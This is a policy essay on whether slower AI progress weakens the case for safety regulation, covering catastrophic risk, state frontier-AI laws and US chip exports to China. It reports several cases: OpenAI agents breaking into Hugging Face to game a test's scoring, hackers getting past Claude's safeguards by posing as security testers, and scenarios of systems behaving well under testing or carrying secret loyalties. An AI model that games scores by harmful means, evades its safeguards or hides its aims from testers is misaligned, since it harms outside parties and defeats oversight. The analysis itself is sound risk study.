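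The economist Brad DeLong gives a commercial version of the argument in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*. He argues that if the best model's edge over the others on Epoch's index has really shrunk from 26 percent to 6, AI is no longer a "winner-take-all" market. In his view, models become interchangeable, and the profits go to whoever builds useful products on top of them. The percentages don't mean much, because the index's zero point is arbitrary, but a company whose model has four close substitutes can't charge what it likes.

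A close race can still end with one dominant company, though. Axios pointed out in its article on Sacks that early leaders in technology often lose to newcomers, as the first search engines lost to Google. But Google then went on to dominate search. Someone looking at the search market in 1997 would have seen vigorous competition and might have expected it to last.

There is much less competition among AI companies' suppliers than among their models. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's chips, Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's, and Google on its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all of these chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own many of the data centres and have invested in the AI companies that rent them. A government or a supplier could gain a good deal of power over AI by deciding who receives chips, even if five companies had identical benchmark scores.

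Power also depends on who can use a model, which rankings of released models don't show. A chart from OpenAI shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $150 in early July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that employees had just received the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, for several weeks OpenAI had a better research assistant than its rivals could buy. A lead of a few weeks matters little in the top row of the table but a lot in the bottom row.

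Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview more deliberately. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before the public release. There are signs that this worked. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The decision was probably wise, but it also meant that one company had a tool for breaking into other people's computers and chose who else could have it. The existence of rivals with similar public benchmark scores did not limit that choice.

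Some researchers share Sacks's fear of concentrated power but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize a government, because coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and AI could replace them. They describe three ways this might happen. A leader could staff the army and civil service with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the state later adopts. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

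Competition between labs protects best against plotters with exclusive access to a powerful model, because defenders could use a rival's model against them. It protects less against secret loyalties, because a government might buy from only one company, and hardly at all against a leader who can order obedient systems from any of five companies. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards such as checks for hidden loyalties and limits on what AI will do for anyone attempting a coup. These should appeal to an official who worries about corporate and state power combining.

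### Rules against concentration and rules against dangerous capabilities

Convergence matters most for rules meant to prevent concentration. Regulators might block a merger between two AI companies, restrict exclusive chip deals, or require companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do. If the companies really are closely matched, there is less need to break up or restrain the leader. But the case for rules about suppliers and unreleased models is about as strong as before, because the benchmark scores don't cover either.

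Rules against dangerous capabilities have a different purpose. They require companies to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, to protect it from theft, or to report serious accidents. The California and New York bills pending in August 2025 were mainly of this kind. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when four other models can do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI that builds its own successors could increase the risk of people losing control. If several companies develop such AI at about the same time, each will have to keep its own system under control.

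If anything, a close race strengthens the case for these rules. A company that can expect its model to lead for seven weeks gives up more than half of that time if it spends an extra month on safety tests while its rivals keep to their schedules. It may do the tests anyway, since a disaster would ruin its reputation and bring lawsuits. But it has a reason to cut them short that a company with a year's lead doesn't, and a rule that binds all the leading companies weakens that reason by making them all wait.

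Convergence also limits what these rules can achieve. If downloadable models are only four months behind, a dangerous capability may soon be available to people who can remove a model's safeguards. Some of those models come from companies outside the United States, and a law on American companies can't recall them. The law could still use the delay, as Project Glasswing did by getting flaws fixed first. Four months is long enough to be useful for repairing software, but probably too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

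Sacks's worry about regulation is most relevant to how legislators write the rules. If officials could refuse a licence for vague reasons, they would have the kind of influence he feared, and heavy paperwork for every developer would favour the largest. A law that required only the few companies with frontier models to test for named dangers and publish the results would give officials much less influence and the largest developers much less of an advantage.

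## Catastrophic risks that do not depend on fast takeoff

Rules that make companies test for named dangers are worth having only if the dangers are real. Sacks's argument depends on the unstated premise that AI couldn't cause a catastrophe without a rapid takeoff.

Safety advocates helped make that premise seem natural. Obsolete notes that they commonly expect uncontrollable AI to arrive after AGI, and some of their best-known scenarios include a takeoff. But a model doesn't have to improve itself, or be good at most human work, to help someone spread a disease or break into a power company's computers. Other dangers require AI that can do most human work, and a long delay before AGI would postpone them. Even these dangers could develop over decades without a sudden jump in ability.

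### Misuse by attackers

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain a dangerous pathogen, grow it and release it. Few people have both the training and the desire to do this. AI could make the training less necessary by explaining why an experiment failed, as a patient expert would. It wouldn't have to invent anything. If it brought a known disease within reach of a few thousand more people, one of them might succeed.

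On 17 July 2025, three weeks before it released GPT-5, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Under its own safety policy, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It still added safeguards against biological attacks that summer, for reasons unrelated to a fast takeoff.

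The best experiment so far found no clear effect from giving novices access to AI models. From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the other group, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

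The trial, published in February 2026, is evidence for Sacks's side because it tested models from the months in question. It suggests that a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of information did. However, so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it didn't include trained biologists. No comparable trial has used the better models of 2026.

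The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. An AI agent can find a way into a network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take or destroy what is there, all without laboratory skills. It can also try many targets at once. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work. These figures come only from Anthropic, and the aim was espionage, which falls far short of a catastrophe.

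Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders watching it, so Mythos might well fail against a well-guarded company. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, Mythos was also reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, which led the White House to briefly explore reviewing models before release.

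A slowdown would delay the next dangerous capability, but existing ones would still spread. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that open-source models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same risks as today's frontier models, unless someone intervenes.

### Losing control slowly

Paul Christiano forecast a slow takeoff in 2018. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how one could still end in disaster. In this scenario, companies and governments train AI to pursue goals they can measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. A weak AI system might reduce both, but for a stronger one, the easiest way to improve the figures might be to discourage people from reporting crimes. Officials notice some of these problems and add new measurements, which AI also learns to satisfy. Eventually people no longer understand their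 own institutions well enough to correct them.

The essay also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would have good reason to behave well during testing. Companies would therefore trust them with more and more work. Years later, even after a slow takeoff, a war or a large cyberattack might trigger a rapid breakdown in which many systems fail together, at a time when people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

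A small example of the measurement problem occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scoring worked. The episode fell far short of Christiano's ending, since the agents weren't running anything that people depended on. But it is good evidence that agents can pursue a score by harmful means their makers never intended, even without a takeoff.

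Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2021 that a catastrophe might happen without any single system going wrong. In his "production web" scenario, a company replaces its managers with AI and grows faster than its rivals, so they replace theirs too. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators and shareholders to follow. Each system does roughly what its company asked, but together they use up land, water and air that people need to survive. The competition that Sacks found reassuring drives this process, because any company that held back would lose business to the others.

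*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need fades as AI takes over these roles. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. Citizens could vote for protection, but they would have less money to campaign with and might get most of their news from AI. Losing economic influence would therefore make it harder for people to keep political and cultural influence.

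There is much less evidence for these last two scenarios than for misuse. Norway is a healthy democracy despite its oil wealth, and governments have often stopped competing companies from ruining shared resources. Both also require AI that can replace most human labour, so Krishnan's claim that AGI isn't imminent is more relevant to them than Sacks's claim about takeoff. Legislators have little reason to pass a law about gradual disempowerment this year if AGI is fifty years away, but much more reason if it is ten years away and arrives gradually.

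### How California and New York define a catastrophe

The two state laws that grew out of the bills pending in August 2025 are mostly about sudden harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's frontier model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

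- gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- ends up "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 by *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. Neither state's definition mentions AGI, self-improvement or takeoff. Both states define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that does not depend on how fast the next model will improve.

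In the law's findings, California's legislators described the frontier as "rapidly evolving" and gave that as a reason for tracking it, so a long slowdown would weaken part of the case for the law. But they also named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers, and warned that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in the future.

The reporting deadlines in these laws would suit a slow takeoff better than a fast one. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, though both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers normally have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In the takeoff that *AI 2027* describes, AI could make years of ordinary progress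 in that time. Legislators who expected such a fast takeoff would probably have required faster reports.

The definitions also leave gaps. Kulveit's disempowerment and the slow decline in Christiano's essay would have no "single incident" to point to. The Hugging Face break-in might not count as a critical safety incident either. A loss of control qualifies only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer can trigger the definition without an injury, but only if the deception undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events.

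Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking just three models above the 10^26 threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and GPT-5 wasn't among them. These estimates may be wrong, because companies rarely publish their training compute, but a new model can clearly be more capable than its predecessor without using more compute. These laws' weaknesses are a good reason to amend them, whatever one thinks about takeoff.

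### The case for adapting

Before GPT-5 came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a better case for restraint than Sacks's. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about great changes. They reject fast takeoff and distinguish inventing AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. Factories, for example, saw little benefit from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, and the gains barely showed in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

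"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and slow adoption gives regulators time to respond to problems.

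This argument doesn't depend on a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI, so they write that it applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They would have had the same reason to oppose drastic rules if GPT-5 had been astonishing. A politician who finds them convincing can therefore drop the claims about GPT-5.

Slow adoption does little to prevent misuse, however, as Narayanan and Kapoor later acknowledged. They wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker doesn't have to go through "the slow process of organizational adoption to cause harm". For misuse they rely instead on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they take computer security as their model. Programs that find software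 flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have gained from them because they know their own systems best. Against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who never use AI.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. They argue that nonproliferation would gain only a few months because rivals catch up that quickly, that defences built around it would fail all at once if someone stole a model, and that it would concentrate power in a few companies. They also object on principle that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Belief in an imminent takeoff is a good example,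 but the danger of AI-assisted hacking is harder to dismiss in this way.

Resilience is a less convincing answer for biology than for software, since screening fails if an attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen. Resilience also needs governments to act. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

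On loss of control, *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. The paper treats deception by AI as an engineering problem that companies already test for. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this argument, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both that adoption will be slow and that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it, that is, making it reliably pursue the goals they intend.

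Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, slower social harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy matter far more than a takeover by a superintelligence. They liken this change of emphasis to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks, although they doubt that accumulative risks would be existential. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for these more diffuse risks.

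*AI as Normal Technology* gives much less support to the slowdown argument in its policy advice than in its forecast. It endorses transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers as policies that help whatever AI turns out to be. California's law contains all three, and New York's contains the first two. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything in the paper, oppose licensing, and still support most of the state regulation Sacks's allies were fighting.

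### How much time a slowdown buys

Slower progress can reduce the risk considerably, but only if people use the extra time. Suppose a new AI capability makes a catastrophic attack possible, the chance of an attack is 2 percent each year until defences are ready, and the defences take four years to build.

| Situation | Years without defences | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress: work starts one year before the capability arrives | 3 | 5.9% |
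| Slow progress: work starts three years before it arrives | 1 | 2.0% |
| Either pace: work starts when it arrives | 4 | 7.8% |

In this example, slow progress cuts the risk by about two thirds if governments start work at the first warning, but doesn't reduce it if they wait until the capability arrives. A fast takeoff could be worse than the first row shows, because several dangerous capabilities might arrive together while people were still working on defences against the first. So Sacks was right that takeoff speed matters. But slow progress only helps if governments prepare early, and they would lose that benefit if they treated it as a reason not to prepare.

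Some preparations take years for reasons unrelated to AI. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up their ability to oversee transformative AI (which it defines as AI at least as important as the industrial revolution) now, because hiring experts and creating institutions is slow and can't wait until the technology arrives. The argument assumes a real possibility of such AI within ten years, so it depends on timelines, though not on especially short ones.

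### How far each policy depends on takeoff

Peter Salib, a legal scholar who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, supported an AI safety bill for some reasons that depend on timelines and others that don't. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) backed an earlier version of the RAISE Act two months before GPT-5 was released. Salib thought Congress was unlikely to pass anything better, and warned that four years is "an eternity in the world of AI". If progress slowed sharply, waiting for Congress would be less risky. But he also gave reasons that would hold at any pace of progress. He argued that the bill was cheap to follow, applied only to companies spending at least $100 million on training, and let them choose their own safeguards.

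Audits are harder to justify because they cost more. According to CSIS, California and New York ended up requiring large developers only to disclose how much they use outside evaluators, while Illinois requires outside evaluation. Even without a fast takeoff, companies have an incentive to grade their own work generously. But the expense is easier to justify the sooner their models become dangerous.

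The case for licensing depends on what a licence is meant to prevent. Refusing to license a model does little to prevent misuse once people can download a similar one. The argument for requiring permission in advance is much stronger if the danger is a takeoff inside a company, because officials might otherwise learn of the problem too late to act. Advocates of an immediate pause must also believe that dangerous AI is close and that waiting for clearer evidence would mean missing the last chance to stop. A slow takeoff would probably leave later chances, although gradual disempowerment might never offer an obvious moment to take one.

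| Policy | Depends on fast takeoff? | Depends on short timelines? | Best argument that needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about safety plans and tests | Hardly | Hardly | Outsiders can check what companies claim about their models |
| Incident reporting | Hardly | Hardly | AI agents have already caused serious incidents |
| Independent audits | A little | Somewhat | Companies have an incentive to grade themselves generously |
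| Licensing before training or release | A good deal | A good deal | Even a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix software |
| Immediate pause | Heavily | Heavily | Society needs time to adapt to AI that replaces human work |

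## Calling AGI distant while racing China

The officials who played down AGI in August 2025 also said that the United States was in an urgent race with China over AI. Opponents of regulation used both claims, though the two seem to conflict. If AGI is decades away, legislators have plenty of time to write careful rules. The argument that the country can't spare the time for rules presumably depends on something momentous happening soon.

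### Winning as market share

Sacks and Krishnan could avoid the contradiction because neither defined winning as building AGI first. In Pittsburgh in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 came out, Sacks said that if American companies had about 80 percent of the AI market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. He said that if Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, had 80 percent, America would have done something very wrong. In a talk the month before, he had applied the same percentage to American technology's share of the world's computing power, MeriTalk reported. He also criticised the spread of state AI bills in that talk, according to CIO Dive.

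Krishnan was more explicit that September. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he said the race was over the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and that America would win by getting most of the world to use its version. "The metric is market share," he said, suggesting it be measured by the number of tokens that models process. Axios thought these would be very hard to count for Chinese systems.

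On this definition, the two claims are consistent. Companies can compete fiercely to sell a technology that never becomes AGI. The competition can also be urgent because customers who build their software around one company's products find it expensive to switch. Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, warned that America "cannot repeat 5G", the mobile technology in which Nvidia believed the country had lost its lead.

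The dates support this reading too. Sacks made his remarks in June and July, and a deal to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates came earlier still. Both preceded the release of GPT-5, which supports Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that disappointment with the model can't have caused the policy.

Mowshowitz also complained that officials had taken the word "race" from the contest to build AGI and applied it to ordinary business. The ambiguity helps them because people will accept much greater risks to win a race to AGI than to win a contest for sales. Krishnan's mention of national security did little to clarify which he meant.

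### Four combinations

What the race implies for policy depends on when AGI arrives and on what the countries are racing for.

| AGI arrives | The race is for | Safety rules | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | AGI | Urgent, but a delay that affects only American companies could be very costly | Restrict them, since chips sold now could help China get there first |
| Soon | Market share | Urgent, and lost sales are a small cost by comparison | Hard to defend |
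| Much later | AGI | There is time to write and test them | Debatable, since today's chips will be obsolete by then |
| Much later | Market share | Weigh today's dangers against lost sales | Sell if it hurts Chinese chipmakers more than it helps Chinese AI developers |

In 2025 Sacks and Krishnan belonged in the bottom row. Their position was consistent, but it gave them a weaker argument against safety rules than the top row would have, because an official who thinks AGI is far away can't also claim that the stakes are as high as in a race to AGI. Arriving a month late might mean losing everything in a race to AGI that ends in a fast takeoff, but in a race for market share it costs about a month's sales, plus some customers who never come back.

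Nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive, so a cautious official would also consider the consequences of being wrong. Selling a powerful chip might bring in some revenue if AGI is distant and do serious harm if it is close, so even an official who doubts that AGI is close has a reason to hesitate.

### The H20 deal

The administration's chip export decisions are a good test of which race it was running. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, but it reversed that decision in July. On 11 August, two days after Sacks's post, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences.

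Taking 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue does not fit a race for market share, though selling the chip does. Axios noted that the White House was taking cash from the companies it wanted to win. Nvidia would keep $85 of every $100 in those sales for research, lower prices or profit.

Trump explained the renewed sales by saying he had told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). He asked for 20 percent, and Huang talked him down to 15. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier linked the sales to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets. Trump also called the H20 "obsolete". If he was right, selling it would probably do little harm, but it was also unlikely to keep Chinese customers loyal for long.

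Critics objected mainly to mixing security with revenue. Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told the Associated Press, in the article Fortune carried, that the payment was an unconstitutional tax on exports. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that "political whim" was driving decisions about what to ban. The deal seems to reflect the president's fondness for bargaining more than Krishnan's theory.

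### Whether selling chips helps China

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, speaking at the same event as Krishnan, objected that selling chips to China defeats the purpose of a race for market share, because Chinese companies can use even older chips to improve their models. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue away from Huawei and so slow its progress. Axios wrote that Beijing might agree, since it had just told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

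Krishnan's answer works only if Huawei could otherwise have made the sale. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* reported that Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need, and had been relying on foreign stock bought before export controls took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a Chinese supplier to make enough in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If Chinese companies wanted a million chips of that quality, Nvidia could sell them 700,000 without taking any orders from Huawei, and China would have more than three times as much new computing power as Huawei alone could provide.

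Krishnan's argument gets stronger over a longer period, because Huawei's revenue pays for research and factories, and a memory shortage won't last forever. The disagreement over chips is therefore partly about timelines. Someone who expects AGI in two years, rather than twenty, will worry more about the 700,000 chips than about the factories. Anthropic was firmly among those who expected it soon. Its co-founder Jack Clark predicted in Washington that September that AI would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" by the end of 2026.

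Another problem with Krishnan's metric is that shares of different parts of the stack can move in opposite directions. If a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips and wins customers from OpenAI, America gains share in chips and loses it in models. Krishnan didn't say how to weigh one against the other. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that even a focus on chips, cloud computing and models is too narrow, since China is concentrating on putting AI to use.

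### The H200 approvals

In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this official on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports, but would now consider each application on its merits. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in a bureau announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which sounds like a race for market share.

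Under the rule, Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It had to certify that the exports wouldn't delay American orders, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. The bureau wrote that it wanted to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. A government interested only in market share would have had no reason for such a cap. The administration also continued to block Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Officials who thought AGI was distant could still reasonably worry about Chinese computing power, which has military uses that don't require AGI.

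Beijing then prevented most of the sales. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that by mid-January Sacks was saying China was "rejecting" the H200. By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any, according to *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026). One of the newspaper's sources said buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) judged that Chinese-made chips had cornered the market by then.

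Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Huang had estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. A full year of sales at the October quarter's rate would have been less than a fifth of that. By contrast, Nvidia had held about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market before American controls tightened.

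The policy failed to gain market share in China. Chinese officials behaved as though Nvidia's sales would hurt their own chipmakers, which suggests Krishnan was right on that point. But Beijing's resistance also exposes a weakness in his strategy, because Beijing can refuse the chips whenever they start to do damage and accept them when its AI developers need them most. The day before Nvidia's announcement, the administration issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely through data centres abroad, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The rule moved the administration closer to Amodei's position.

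### Sacks on pessimism

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks called fear of AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that America could lose the AI race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He also criticised Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. The race argument is strong against a moratorium, because fewer data centres would leave American companies with less computing power whatever they were racing for. It is much weaker against a law that makes companies publish their safety plans, and Sacks didn't distinguish between the two kinds of measure when he cited 1,200 laws.

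Sacks also cited a Stanford survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. That gap doesn't show that safety rules cause pessimism or that removing them would reduce it. China has not ignored safety. Transformer reported in September 2025 that a Chinese standards body had published an AI safety framework that appeared to take loss of control seriously.

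### What safety rules cost

If the race is for market share, the cost of a rule matters a great deal, but there are few good figures. In July 2026, soon after he left the White House, Krishnan complained in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy* that developers would have to hire lawyers to deal with fifty sets of state rules, but he didn't estimate the expense. His best example was Meta's Muse Spark, which he couldn't use in Europe because, he said, Meta found launching there too complicated. If so, regulation did lose an American company customers, though European rules cover far more than catastrophic risk.

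As a rough calculation, suppose a frontier law requires each company to employ 20 people at $500,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, so the law would cost it 0.05 percent of revenue. If all fifty states passed such laws and each required a separate team, the bill would be $500 million, or 2.5 percent. By comparison, the administration charged Nvidia 15 percent of its H20 sales. A $500 million bill would ruin a startup, but few startups train models large enough for the California and New York laws to cover.

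At $10 million each, five companies would spend $50 million a year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the disasters it might prevent. If the only danger were $1 billion in property damage, California's threshold, the law would have to cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points to break even, which is a lot to expect of a disclosure rule. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, cutting the yearly chance by one in 20,000 would be enough. The economic case therefore depends mostly on very large disasters and on the value of lives.

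Official estimates of paperwork also deserve some suspicion. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its H200 rule to bring in 100 more licence applications a year and add a total of 28.3 hours of work, about 17 minutes per application. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warned exporters that just collecting the information needed to apply would be costly. Safety advocates who say a law would cost little to comply with may also be underestimating the cost.

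For a company trying to stay ahead, delay would probably be worse than paperwork. Waiting three months for a licence could erase its lead, while publishing a safety plan need not hold up a release. Krishnan accepted a short delay in some cases. After the dispute over model releases that June, he defended giving the government a few days' early access to models with advanced hacking abilities.

### Trust as a selling point

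Rules can also help companies win customers. If most Americans doubt that AI will do more good than harm, some will be reluctant to use it, and independent tests might reassure them. The Bureau of Industry and Security used similar reasoning in its H200 rule, which requires outside laboratories to check the chips because their results are more credible than the manufacturer's. American companies might also benefit abroad. According to Transformer, China's DeepSeek reportedly wrote less secure code for users who said they worked for groups the Chinese government disliked. A rival could attract customers by proving that its model didn't do this.

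However, many customers care more about other things. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) attributes growing business interest in downloadable models to their cost, the control they give users and uncertainty about regulation. Safeguards can also drive customers away. Krishnan told Law Disrupted that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the leading closed models refused to help the company defend itself because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese downloadable model, which worked well. Requiring testing and disclosure wouldn't have caused that problem, but punishing companies for every misuse of their models might well make it worse.

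There is little evidence on how many sales companies gain by being trusted or lose by adding safeguards. Both effects are probably small for the transparency laws that California and New York passed, so a race for market share is a poor reason to oppose them. It is a better reason to oppose slow licensing or conflicting rules in fifty states.

### Others who invoke the race

Sacks returned to the subject in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a downloadable model that came close to the best American ones. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote, according to Axios, adding that the country could deal with risks "in a targeted way". A year earlier he had found it reassuring that several American companies were closely matched, and now he treated a close Chinese rival as a reason for light regulation. The two positions are compatible,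 since he wanted Americans to hold most of the market. But if a comfortable lead is evidence that light regulation works and a narrow one is evidence that the country needs it, the size of the lead doesn't affect the conclusion.

Krishnan's position had shifted more. He told Law Disrupted that America's lead was small, that "we are riding this exponent", and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical. He didn't say that AGI was close, and he may have been thinking of data centres and customers. Still, if models are improving that quickly, their dangers are probably growing quickly too, and it is hard to see why governments should wait to address those dangers while hurrying to advance the technology.

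AI companies deserve the same scrutiny. According to Axios, chief executives argue that they can't slow down because China would catch up, a belief that also suits their commercial interests. Anthropic's position is at least consistent, since it expects very powerful AI soon and wants to deny China the chips. But export controls also handicap its Chinese competitors, just as exports help Nvidia. Its proposal that the government should be able to block unsafe releases is better evidence of sincerity because it would bind Anthropic too. Even so, a company that warns about a race while taking part in it relies on the claim that it is safer than whoever would take its place, and outsiders can't easily test that.

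Safety advocates who say their case doesn't depend on AGI being imminent would be more convincing if they said which of their policies they would drop if they learned AGI was thirty years away.

Advocates who support export controls also cite the race with China. thezvi wrote in August 2025 that America was well ahead of China and that the controls were still vital. These claims are consistent because a lead gives American companies time to make their models safe. But anyone who values the lead for this reason must also count it against a safety rule when the rule shortens the lead. The lead was already small in 2026, when downloadable models were only about four months behind.

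## Rules tied to capability trends instead of single releases

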